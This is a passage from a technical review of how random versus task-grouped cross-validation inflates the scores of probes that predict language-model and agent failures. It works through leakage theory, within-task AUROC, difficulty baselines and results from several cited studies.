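| Runs per task | Tasks fail 50% of the time | 40% or 60% | 30% or 70% | 10% or 90% |
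|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

AUROC follows the same pattern but is up to about 0.05 higher in some cells because it also uses the size of the majority.

When failure rates differ widely between tasks, the optimism is 0.26 with only two runs per task. Collecting more runs per task makes the random-split estimate a worse guide to accuracy on new tasks, because each test run then has more runs from the same task in the training set. Random-split accuracy stops rising at q, however, because knowing the task doesn't help predict which of its runs will go against the trend. When failure rates vary less, q is lower and it takes more runs to get near it.

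Real failure rates seldom form two neat groups. If they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a probe that used only each task's failure rate would reach an accuracy of 0.75 and an AUROC of 0.83. A probe can therefore score an AUROC above 0.8 on a random split by learning only how often each task fails.

If all tasks have the same failure rate, there is no leakage, even if that rate is far from 50%. For example, if every task failed 80% of the time, a fingerprint probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 under both splits.

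### When the bias goes the other way

The table assumes that, given a task's failure rate, the outcome of one run does not affect the outcomes of the others. Deliberately balanced datasets break this assumption, and random splits can then make a probe look worse than it is.

Suppose each task has two runs, one failed and one successful. Under five random folds, when one run is in the test set, the task's other run is in the training set about 80% of the time. A fingerprint probe then gives the test run the other run's label, which is always wrong. In the remaining 20% of cases it guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and its AUROC is about 0.02. Under task-grouped folds both are 0.50 again. Reversing the probe's predictions would raise its accuracy on the random split to 0.90, but it would still be guessing on new tasks.

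As in the earlier two-fold example with a pooled AUROC of 0.20, the cause is that holding out runs with one outcome leaves fewer of them for training. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that when an evaluator holds out one of N examples, the share of positives left for training is 1/(N − 1) lower if that example is positive than if it is negative. This shift is tiny in a dataset of 1,000 runs, but a fingerprint probe in effect computes a separate average for each task, so the N that matters is the number of runs per task. If five of a task's ten runs failed, a failed run has four failures among its nine siblings, while a successful run has five. With five random folds, a probe that predicts the majority outcome among the task's training runs would be right only about 26% of the time. The shift is largest when a task has just two runs, one of each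 outcome.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports this problem with real hidden states. Yen trained the probe on 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taken from pairs of prompts about the same question. In each pair, only one prompt contained text that contradicted the model's knowledge. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with a random split of the rows and 0.56 when pairs were kept together. It reached about 0.88 at the best layer, so the hidden states did carry the information, though less clearly at layer 8. Yen concludes that accuracy under the leaky split should not be used to choose a layer.

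Research on probes often uses paired data, because pairs that differ only in the property of interest make good contrasts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* keeps the immediate and long-term versions of each question in the same fold to stop the probe from using the shared text as a shortcut. This precaution is right, but when the two versions have opposite labels, memorising the shared text would lower the probe's score and could hide a real signal.

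Statements can also be grouped by a shared subject, without being explicit pairs. Suppose a dataset of true and false statements about cities has five of each for every country. If a random split puts four true statements about India and two false ones in the training set, the test set gets one true and three false. A probe that learned to associate India with truth will do worse than chance on those four. In small balanced datasets, an accuracy well below 0.5 is a reason to look for such groups.

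### The bias as a covariance

In *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) prove that cross-validation is unbiased if test and training data are related in the same way as they will be in use. This condition generalises the earlier distinction between new runs of known tasks and new tasks. They criticise earlier work for treating cross-validation as unsuitable whenever data are correlated. The bias depends on whether the training folds hold more information about the test examples than the full training data will hold about future ones.

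Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the analysis to classifiers. For a prediction ŷ and an outcome y, each either 0 or 1, the error is ŷ − (2ŷ − 1)y, which is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. Only the product of ŷ and y depends on how the two are related. If a run's outcome in use is independent of the training data, as it would be for an unrelated new task, the result is

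error on new tasks − cross-validated error = 2 Cov(ŷ, y),

where the covariance is the average of ŷy minus the product of the averages of ŷ and y, for given hidden states.

In the fingerprint example, the probe under random folds predicts failure for half of all runs, and 90% of these do fail, so the average of ŷy is 0.45. Half of all runs fail, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20. The bias is therefore 2 × 0.20 = 0.40, which matches the difference between the true error of 0.50 and the cross-validated error of 0.10. With one failed and one successful run per task, the average of ŷy is only 0.05, so the covariance is −0.20 and the bias is −0.40.

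AUROC is harder to decompose because it compares pairs of runs. Yuval and Rosset instead correct the two rates it depends on at each threshold, which are the shares of positives and of negatives that score above the threshold. In the fingerprint example, these rates are 0.9 and 0.1 at a threshold of 0.5, and the correction moves both to 0.5.

The choice of classifier affects the size of the bias, but Rabinowicz and Rosset stress that the cause is how the data are related. Even a model that doesn't explicitly use group membership fits the peculiarities of its training groups through its ordinary weights. Their analysis of Black Friday purchases shows that this can also lead to choosing the wrong model. They trained three models on the transactions of 100 customers to predict how much other customers would spend. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error of all three and failed to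 pick the best, which used only the product category. The larger models also used traits such as age and gender, which are the same in all of a customer's transactions and so probably served partly to identify individual customers.

Both papers propose keeping the random folds and adding an estimate of the bias. This requires a model of how outcomes vary between groups, whereas grouped folds need only the group identifiers. Rabinowicz and Rosset object that leaving out one group at a time ties the number of folds to the number of groups, and that it can be biased when groups differ greatly in size. Using five folds, each containing many tasks, avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

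### Fewer training tasks as a second cause of the gap

Leakage may not explain all of the difference between the two estimates. With 100 tasks and five folds, both splits train on about 800 runs, but these come from nearly all 100 tasks under the random split and only 80 under the grouped split. Anyone who uses the probe will train it on all 100 tasks, so the grouped estimate, which comes from somewhat less varied training data, may be slightly too low. Rabinowicz and Rosset note that smaller training folds add this kind of bias and that people usually ignore it. In medicine, where researchers choose between the same two kinds of split, critics of splitting by person have argued that having fewer people in the training data could explain much of the gap.

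If A(T) is the expected AUROC on new tasks of a probe trained on T tasks, then for 100 tasks and five folds

optimism = [random-split estimate − A(100)] + [A(100) − A(80)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the random split overstates performance on new tasks. The second is the cost of training on fewer tasks. A learning curve over the number of tasks shows how large it is:

1. Keep the grouped test folds as they are.
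2. For each test fold, pick 20, 40 and 60 of the 80 training tasks at random, with all their runs. Train a probe on each selection and one on all 80 tasks.
3. Score the same test fold with every probe, repeat with several random selections, and average the AUROCs for each number of tasks.

Suppose this gives the following invented results:

| Training tasks | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
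| AUROC on new tasks | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The curve 0.77 − 3/T fits these numbers well and predicts 0.74 for 100 tasks. If the random split gives 0.88, the optimism is 0.15, and only about 0.01 of it comes from training on fewer tasks. On the same curve, the loss in accuracy from training on fewer tasks would be larger for a study with 20 tasks. Five-fold cross-validation would train each probe on 16 tasks and give about 0.58, while a probe trained on all 20 would reach 0.62. Using more folds reduces the loss, since with ten folds each probe trains on 90% of the tasks.

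The curve's horizontal axis has to be the number of tasks, because adding runs of the same tasks adds little variety. If the curve is still rising steeply at the largest number of tasks, the extrapolation is uncertain, and it may be better to conclude that the probe needs more tasks. In the fingerprint example, the curve would be flat at 0.50, so a shortage of tasks could not explain any of the gap.

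A further check removes the difference in training data altogether. For each fold, the evaluator sets aside 20 whole tasks and two of the ten runs of every other task, then trains one probe on the remaining 640 runs. The evaluator tests that probe on both the 160 held-out runs of familiar tasks, meaning those it trained on, and the 200 runs of new tasks. Over the five folds, each task is new once and familiar four times. Because the same probe is tested on both sets, a consistent advantage on familiar tasks cannot come from a difference in the amount of training data.

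## The same probe scored under random and grouped folds

The most direct way to measure how much random folds overstate a probe's accuracy is to score the same probe again on the same data with grouped folds. Researchers usually present this comparison as a robustness check. In most of the cases below, the headline score falls by less than 0.01, but some findings that depend on the same scores change much more.

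### Problems that supply both labels

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) test whether a linear probe can detect that a model is working from a wrong intermediate result. Their problems are chains of two to four arithmetic steps. To corrupt a problem, they replace an earlier answer in the model's context with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to the correct value or multiplying it by 10. The probe reads the hidden states at one layer and predicts whether the context is clean or corrupted.

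Across five models, the probe's AUROC is between 0.991 and 0.997 with ordinary stratified folds and between 0.992 and 0.998 with grouped folds, which keep all versions of a problem together. The two estimates differ by at most 0.003 for any model. The grouped estimate is higher for four of the five models in the paper's table, but for three according to its text. Two of the five are Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning, and their results are identical to three decimal places, so there may be only four separate comparisons.

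Goel and colleagues conclude that leakage between folds does not explain the probe's success. They are probably right, but their experiment was very unlikely to show otherwise. With five random folds, a test example has another version of its problem in the training set at least about 80% of the time, but recognising the problem does not help the probe choose a label, because every problem appears in a clean version and at least one corrupted version. Recognition should, if anything, lower the random-split estimate, as in the earlier example with one failed and one successful run per task.

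The differences are too small to show that this happened. The grouped AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006 across folds. Elsewhere in the paper, the stratified AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B at the same layer is 0.985 instead of 0.995, so repeating the analysis changed the score more than regrouping the folds did. Scores this close to 1 also limit how much a random split can overstate the AUROC. If the grouped AUROC is 0.992, the random-split estimate can be at most 0.008 higher.

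Goel and colleagues also ask whether a corrupted step leads to a wrong final answer, which probably depends on the problem. They do not train a probe on that outcome, but reuse the corruption probe's scores, which predict it no better than chance (AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.53). A probe trained on the final outcome would have been a harder test, because it could have learned which problems tend to go wrong, and its scores might then have differed between random and grouped folds.

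Their grouping is also narrower than they suggest. They write that the grouped folds share no template, but all 500 problems come from just 12 templates, about 42 each, so problems from the same template almost certainly appear in both the training and test folds.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) studies a label balanced in much the same way. For each of five language models, Zolfaghari fine-tunes one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers to the same questions. A linear probe then classifies activations by which copy they came from. Grouping by question lowers AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models, and by 0.0192 for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest drop.

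Recognising questions could explain these small falls only if some questions had just one label. Zolfaghari discarded answers of ten tokens or fewer, which may have left some questions with one label, and a random split would help the probe on those. Ordinary variation between sets of folds may account for the rest.

Fine-tuning of any kind might leave a mark on a model's activations. As a control in the same study, Zolfaghari therefore fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to correctness and trained a probe to tell them apart. The original cross-validation leaked because the data contained pairs of identical or very similar activations. With grouped folds, the AUROC is still about 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards in all five models, so these duplicates can have added no more than about 0.01 at those layers. A linear probe can therefore detect fine-tuning whatever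 the training data contain.

A probe that passes this kind of check can still fail under other changes. When Zolfaghari rephrased the questions, the main probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

Yen's paired prompts also had balanced labels but produced a large gap in the opposite direction at layer 8. The results probably differ because the hidden states showed the label more clearly in some studies than in others. At that layer, Yen's probe could use little besides the text that the two prompts shared. The probes of Goel and colleagues and of Zolfaghari had a much stronger signal, which could outweigh whatever they had memorised.

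### Words whose variants share a label

In *Learning to Read Out*, all members of a group have the same label, the arrangement most prone to leakage. The probes in this comparison read weights instead of hidden states. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and it combines that row with the last hidden state to score the token as a possible next one. Each probe predicts from a token's row whether the token belongs to one of 35 categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. The forms "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space are separate tokens with separate rows, but belong to the same category.

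A random split of the tokens often puts variants of the same word in both the training and test sets. This affects 1,199 of the 3,249 positive test tokens, or 37%. Keeping the variants together lowers the median balanced accuracy across categories from 0.874 to 0.841 for Pythia-160M, and by 0.060 for the larger Pythia-1B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives.

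The fall of 0.033 is an average over tokens that have a variant in the training set and tokens that don't. If accuracy on negatives stayed the same, the share of positives the probe recognised fell by 6.6 percentage points. If that whole loss came from the 37% with variants, the share recognised in that group fell by about 18 points. These estimates are rough because the published figures are medians over categories.

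One category, noun.relation, falls to chance under the grouped split, with a balanced accuracy of 0.500 at every checkpoint. It covers 24 tokens from only 14 words, and *Learning to Read Out* attributes the category's accuracy under the random split to variants of the same words. That is probably correct, although only about eight of the tokens are in the test set. The grouped split also leaves only about nine words to train on, which may have contributed to the low score.

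The gap depends on how long the language model has trained. After 256 or 512 of Pythia-160M's 143,000 training steps, the typical difference between the two splits is at most 0.005, even though the probes can already detect most categories at step 512. By the end of training, the grouped estimate is about 0.04 lower in the typical category. A plausible explanation is that the rows of a word's variants become especially similar only later, and that before then, seeing one variant in training does little to help a probe classify the others.

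The probes were meant to establish when the categories become detectable, and grouping barely affects the answer. Under both splits, the median category first becomes reliably detectable at step 256, and 33 of the 35 categories make their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. For final accuracy, the grouped figure is the better one to use.

### Repeated attempts at mathematics problems

The comparison by Subhnil and colleagues is closer to the task of predicting failed runs. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each attempted 35,854 mathematics problems, nearly all of them four times, which gave 144,000 runs per model. The probe is a small transformer with 15.5 or 17.1 million parameters, far larger than a linear probe. It reads hidden states from two layers at successive steps of the reasoning and predicts whether the final answer is correct.

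About 70% of the runs are used for training and 30% for testing. Under the random split, which keeps the share of correct answers the same in both sets, 97.6% of test runs share a problem with at least one training run. This is close to the 97.3% expected by chance, because the other three runs of a problem all land in the test set with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. On average, a test run has 2.1 of the other three runs of its problem in the training set.

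The table gives the results under both splits. "Missed" is the share of failed runs that the probe gives at least a 50% chance of being correct. The three types of failure are explained below.

| Measure | 4B, random | 4B, grouped | 8B, random | 8B, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.809 |
| AUROC after controls | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.727 | 0.722 |
| Missed, out of reach | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.797 |
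| Missed, fatal step | 0.742 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| Missed, near miss | 0.469 | 0.490 | 0.522 | 0.466 |
| Fatal step minus near miss, after controls | +0.085 | +0.037 | +0.119 | +0.125 |

AUROC is only 0.003 higher under random folds than under grouped folds for the smaller model, and 0.008 higher for the larger one. Neither difference exceeds the standard deviation across five retrainings of the probe on new grouped splits, which is 0.005 and 0.008 respectively. The result is the same after removing what run length, problem difficulty and three other simple variables can predict.

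This is surprising because the conditions for leakage seem to hold. More than half of the failed runs are on problems the model had almost no chance of solving, so the outcomes of other runs on the same problem should be informative. There are at least two possible explanations. The probe may not have trained long enough to memorise tens of thousands of problems, since its training stopped early, after at most 20 passes through the data. The hidden states may also already show how hard a problem is, in which case the outcomes of other runs would add little. Much of the available signal does not depend on recognising the problem. A classifier that uses only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work, reaches an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one on new problems.

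### What a stable AUROC can hide

Subhnil and colleagues mainly wanted to know which failures the probe misses. They sampled continuations from points along each failed run to see whether the model could still have reached the right answer. In some runs, it could not have done so even from the start. In others, it could have until one step, after which almost no continuation succeeded. The remaining failures were near misses, in which the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested.

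They asked whether the probe misses runs with a fatal step more often than near misses, after controlling for run length, the position of the answer, problem difficulty and the highest chance of success found at any point in the run. Before evaluating the probes, they decided that only a difference above 0.08 would count as an effect. For the 4B model, the difference is +0.085 under the random split and +0.037 under the grouped split. The random split therefore supports an effect for both models, but the grouped split supports one only for the 8B model, whose difference hardly changes between splits.

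The 95% confidence intervals for the 4B model are 0.061 to 0.110 under the random split and 0.012 to 0.064 under the grouped split. The random-split interval includes 0.08, so even the random-split result was not secure. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.048 would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But the intervals were computed by resampling the problems, which omits some of the variation from retraining the probe. Training the 4B probe with a different loss function on grouped data raised the estimate from 0.037 to 0.052, so retraining may explain part of the gap.

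Grouping also removes a smaller finding. Under the random split, the 4B probe misses runs with a fatal step slightly more often than runs where the answer was out of reach (0.742 against 0.717). Under the grouped split, the difference is −0.003, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.012.

Leakage could have produced some of these changes. If the model can sometimes solve a problem, some sibling runs in the training set will be correct, and a probe that has learned to identify the problem may overestimate the chance that a failed run is correct. This would explain why the probe misses more runs with a fatal step under the random split for both models. Leakage alone does not account for the whole pattern, because the random split raises the miss rate on near misses for the 8B model but lowers it for the 4B model.

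AUROC cannot reveal such changes, because it only compares correct runs with failed ones. Runs with a fatal step and near misses are both failed runs, so AUROC never compares them with each other. Suppose three correct runs receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, while a run with a fatal step receives 0.6 and a near miss 0.4. The correct run scores higher in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Swapping the scores of the two failed runs leaves the AUROC unchanged. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the swap changes which failed run the probe misses, from the one with the fatal step to the near miss.

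Near misses are also too few to change the overall AUROC much. For the 4B model, they make up 1,221 of 23,837 failed test runs, or 5%. AUROC averages over all failed runs, so if the probe's AUROC for near misses against correct runs fell by 0.10, the overall AUROC would fall by only 0.005. Miss rates also depend on the threshold, which does not affect AUROC.

An evaluator has to recompute each result under grouped folds to find out whether leakage affects it. This applies to differences between subgroups, miss rates at a threshold, the choice of layer and comparisons between probes.

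### Gains from adding features

Comparisons between classifiers are especially vulnerable to leakage, because it may help one classifier more than the other. Zhao's linear classifiers, which use the structure of agent runs as input instead of activations, show how large this effect can be. The baseline uses the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. A larger version adds four features that describe how steps depend on earlier ones, such as the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. The comparison measures the gain in AUROC from adding these features.

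Both versions use the same folds, so any effect of the split on the gain comes from the difference between their optimisms:

gain under random folds − gain under grouped folds = optimism of the larger version − optimism of the baseline.

In the collection of 600 SWE-agent runs on 35 tasks, leakage inflated the larger version's AUROC more than the smaller version's. The larger version's gain was +0.085 under random folds and −0.011 under task-grouped folds, a difference of 0.096. If leakage had inflated both AUROCs equally, the gain would have been unbiased even though both were too high.

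The earlier result about linear classifiers suggests why. A linear classifier can separate more arbitrary sets of tasks with eight features than with four. Eight are too few to memorise an arbitrary labelling of 35 tasks, but the agent succeeded on only five of them. A classifier that learns roughly where those five lie in feature space can predict most of the successes in the test set. Zhao does not test this explanation, but the gain also shrinks under grouped folds when the baseline is stronger. It falls from +0.125 to +0.006 when the baseline also includes two nonlinear functions of run length, and from +0.065 to +0.010 when it includes counts of reads, writes and calls to each tool as well.

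The shortage of successful tasks also makes the grouped estimates less reliable. With some of the more flexible models, both versions score between 0.43 and 0.47 under grouped folds, below chance. As Zhao also concludes, the results for this collection therefore don't establish that the gain holds on new tasks. The extra features may still be useful.

In tau-bench, a collection of 660 runs in which agents use databases on behalf of customers, the gain from the extra features shrinks from +0.046 with random folds to +0.028 with grouped folds, so about 60% of it remains. In a collection of web-browsing runs, the extra features don't help under either split. The gain is −0.009 with random folds and −0.014 with grouped folds.

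This check cannot test the largest gain in the study, +0.142 on SWE-Gym, because that collection, like tau2-bench, has only one run per task. However, the gain falls to −0.006 when the baseline includes the nonlinear functions of run length.

### The gaps side by side

The table collects the paired results, including Yen's comparison and the one from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, both described earlier. The measures differ, so the gaps should not be averaged or finely ranked.

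| Comparison | Unit kept together | Measure | Random | Grouped | Random minus grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, corrupted context | Problem | AUROC | 0.991 to 0.997 | 0.992 to 0.998 | −0.003 to +0.003 |
| Zolfaghari, fine-tuned on right or wrong answers | Question | AUROC | – | – | Mostly below 0.007, at most 0.019 |
| Yen, conflicting context, layer 8 | Pair of prompts | Accuracy | 0.244 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
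| *Belief State Geometry* | Sequence | Variance explained | 0.986 | 0.976 | +0.010 |
| *Learning to Read Out*, Pythia-160M | Word | Balanced accuracy | 0.874 | 0.841 | +0.033 |
| *Learning to Read Out*, Pythia-1B | Word | Balanced accuracy | – | – | +0.060 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, correctness, 4B | Problem | AUROC | 0.817 | 0.814 | +0.003 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, correctness, 8B | Problem | AUROC | 0.817 | 0.809 | +0.008 |
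| Subhnil and colleagues, failure types, 4B | Problem | Difference in miss rate | +0.085 | +0.037 | +0.048 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, failure types, 8B | Problem | Difference in miss rate | +0.119 | +0.125 | −0.006 |
| Zhao, SWE-agent | Task | Gain in AUROC | +0.085 | −0.011 | +0.096 |
| Zhao, tau-bench | Task | Gain in AUROC | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.018 |
| Zhao, web browsing | Task | Gain in AUROC | −0.009 | −0.014 | +0.005 |

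The amount of overlap poorly predicts the size of the gap. In the mathematics study, nearly every test run has a sibling in the training set, yet AUROC changes by less than 0.01. In *Learning to Read Out*, only 37% of the positive test tokens have a variant in the training set, but the gap is several times larger. How labels are distributed within groups matters more, as the theory predicts. Variants of a word always share a label, whereas each problem in the balanced designs has examples of both labels.

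The gap between random and grouped scores also depends on the strength of the genuine signal. It is small for the two balanced designs with AUROCs near 1, but Yen's probe, at a layer with a weak signal, fell far below chance under grouped folds.

The number of groups probably matters too. A probe has much less to memorise in 35 tasks, only five of which have any successes, than in 35,854 problems. But the studies differ in many other ways, including the type of classifier and the number of runs per task, so the table does not isolate the effect of the number of groups.

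Published gaps between random-fold and grouped-fold scores may also be smaller than typical ones. Researchers whose result disappears under grouped folds have good reason to redesign the study or drop the result, and may never publish the random-split figure, while those whose result survives can report the comparison as a robustness check.

The table also doesn't include a linear probe on hidden states that predicts failure from about ten attempts at each of a few hundred tasks, a case for which the theory predicts some of the largest gaps. The mathematics study has four attempts per problem and a much larger probe, and Zhao's classifiers use eight features instead of thousands. The small changes in AUROC in the mathematics study are therefore weak grounds for using random folds with repeated agent runs.

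## Repeated attempts at one task, and the difficulty that grouped folds leave in

Task-grouped folds stop a probe from using what it memorised about a task, but the probe can still estimate how hard a new task is. Suppose an agent usually fails to fix bugs that come with long, vague reports. A probe that has learned this from 400 training tasks will give a high failure score to all ten runs of a new task with such a report. The grouped estimate is right to count this ability, because it carries over to future tasks. But the ten scores will be nearly the same, so they won't show which of the runs will fail. To test whether a probe can predict that, an evaluator has to compare its scores on failed and successful runs of the same task.

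### Splitting AUROC by task

AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. In some of these pairs both runs belong to the same task, and in the rest they belong to different tasks. If w is the share of pairs from the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × between-task AUROC.

For tasks t with P_t failed and N_t successful runs,

w = Σ P_t N_t / (Σ P_t × Σ N_t).

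Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use this identity, and so does Bulut (2026) in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of how language models reason about mathematics. When the data come from several models, both studies treat each combination of model and task as a separate group, so that the two runs in a within-task pair differ only in how the attempt went.

The two Django tasks described earlier had one failure in ten runs and nine in ten. A scorer could ignore the runs themselves and give every run of the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful ones gives 100 pairs. In 18 of them, both runs belong to the same task and tie, so within-task AUROC is 0.5. In 81 of the other 82, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the failed run scores higher.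 The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.90.

As the number of tasks grows, w becomes very small. If all T tasks have the same number of runs, w cannot exceed 1/T. Extra runs per task don't raise w, because they multiply the same-task pairs and the total number of pairs by the same factor. For 500 tasks, half like the easy Django task and half like the hard one, w would be 0.00072. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found 0.00068 in a real collection of 500 coding tasks with ten runs each. At that value, improving a probe from random to perfect ranking within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003.

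Pooling runs from several models also inflates apparent skill. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, score each attempt by combining the agent's ability with the task's predicted difficulty. When they gave every task the same difficulty, AUROC was still 0.715, because stronger agents succeed more often. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised AUROC to 0.806, although such scores cannot rank two tasks from the same benchmark.

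### Computing within-task AUROC

The evaluator takes the out-of-fold predictions from task-grouped folds, drops every task whose runs all had the same outcome, computes an AUROC for each remaining task and averages the results. Grouped folds keep all runs of a task in one test fold, so the same probe scores both runs in every pair that the AUROC compares. Differences in scale between folds, which can distort a pooled AUROC, therefore do not affect each task's AUROC.

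The average depends on how much weight each task gets. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight by the number of pairs, so a task with five failures in ten runs (25 pairs) counts almost three times as much as a task with one failure (9 pairs). *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of signs of correctness in diffusion language models, gives mixed problems equal weight. Bulut weights by the number of failures and also reports the pair-weighted figure. If the choice of weights changes the conclusion, a few tasks probably dominate the average.

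Within-task AUROC can be computed only on mixed tasks, which the model solves in some runs and fails in others, and the number of mixed tasks depends on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r runs is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For q = 0.9, this is 18% with two runs and 65% with ten. In the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, only 203 of the 500 coding tasks were mixed for one model and 174 for another, even with ten attempts. Mixed tasks are also the only ones where it matters which run to stop.

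A difficulty baseline has the proper within-task AUROC of 0.5 when all runs of a task get the same score. Scoring each run by the failure rate of the task's other runs keeps its own outcome out of the score, but it makes within-task AUROC 0, as Bulut points out. As in the balanced datasets described earlier, a failed run has one fewer failure among the other runs than a successful run of the same task does, so it always scores lower.

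### How far difficulty alone can go

A difficulty oracle scores each run by how often its task fails, which shows how high a pooled AUROC can get without any information about the run itself. On 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.945 for the oracle, slightly above the 0.85 to 0.94 they give for recent failure predictors. Bulut ran a similar test on 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Scoring each solution by the success rate of the problem's other solutions gave an AUROC of 0.873, although for 92% of the problems there was only one other solution to use. Bulut reports that published probes predicting correctness from hidden states reach 0.79 to 0.95.

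Such figures show how much of a probe's pooled AUROC could come from difficulty, but not how much actually does. The oracle uses labelled attempts at the task under test, which grouped folds withhold from a probe. A fairer comparison is a question-only baseline, a classifier that uses only information available before the run starts and is tested on the same grouped folds.

These baselines vary widely in strength. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the text of the bug report and the repository name to reach a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on 67,074 runs of OpenHands, another coding agent. For a collection covering ten domains, they used only each task's domain and the difficulty tier assigned to it in the benchmark. This gave 0.826, which was 0.134 higher than a classifier that reads the run itself. They also tested EarlyEval, a published system for predicting outcomes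 early, which reached up to 0.72 on the OpenHands runs before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC at that point was necessarily 0.5, because runs of the same task did not yet differ.

When each task has only one run, there are no within-task pairs to compare, so the remaining option is to test whether the probe adds anything to a question-only baseline. Bulut preregistered such a test. The baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level and topic, five simple counts from the problem text, and the model's name. The larger classifier added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, including how uncertain the model was about the next token and how much its hidden states moved. On held-out problems, AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167. For a related outcome, whether the model could solve the problem from scratch within 4,096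 tokens, AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.785.

This test could not have settled much, because the main comparison used 33 runs. Dropping the difficulty level from both classifiers raised the baseline's score to 0.914, which is hard to explain except as noise. Bulut therefore describes the result as a failure to detect a gain and does not claim that the gain is zero. For one of the two models, the baseline already scored 1.00 on its 16 runs, so no added feature could have improved on it.

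*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for factual questions. Its strongest baselines include the question's category, and the rate of correct answers ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% between categories. Hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, a gain within the noise between folds. Hidden states did much better at predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, with a gain of 7.4 points over a classifier based on the prompt's words. The paper attributes this difference to refusal being the model's own decision, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

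### Hidden states of coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested probes on ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks, the setting where the theory predicts large optimism. The models were Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They fed each recorded run back through its model up to the end of the first, third, fifth or tenth turn and took the last token's hidden state at several layers. They then fitted logistic probes with task-grouped folds and chose the penalty in inner grouped folds.

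Mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one Qwen setting, with an AUROC of 0.551, differed significantly from chance after correction for the number of tests. The same procedure scored 1.000 when the researchers added a feature that encoded the outcome, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the near-chance results. For Laguna-XS.2, 142 mixed tasks were enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but not 0.53. Pooled AUROC was 0.107 higher than within-task AUROC.

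A much simpler predictor, which used only the number of tokens so far, the logarithm of that number and the number of turns, beat the best Laguna-XS.2 probe on the pooled measure by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Its within-task AUROC was about 0.50. After one turn, most of the tokens probably belong to the instructions and the bug report, which are the same in all ten runs, so the count mainly distinguishes one task from another.

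Probes could also recover this information from the hidden states. They explained up to 98% of the variance in run length and identified the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Grouping by task does not prevent a probe from using the repository, because other tasks from the same repository remain in the training folds. If bugs in one codebase are harder to fix than bugs in another, a probe can learn the difference and apply it to new tasks. The failure probes had easy access to the repository's identity, but this does not prove that they relied on it.

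Because of memory limits, the researchers left out Laguna-XS.2 runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which removed 61 of the 203 mixed tasks. Their result therefore covers the early turns of fairly short runs.

### Later turns and weaker agents

Run-specific signal is easier to find later in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained classifiers for the SWE-agent collection on visible behaviour, such as error messages, repeated actions and the variety of tools the agent used, again with task-grouped folds.

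| Turns observed | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

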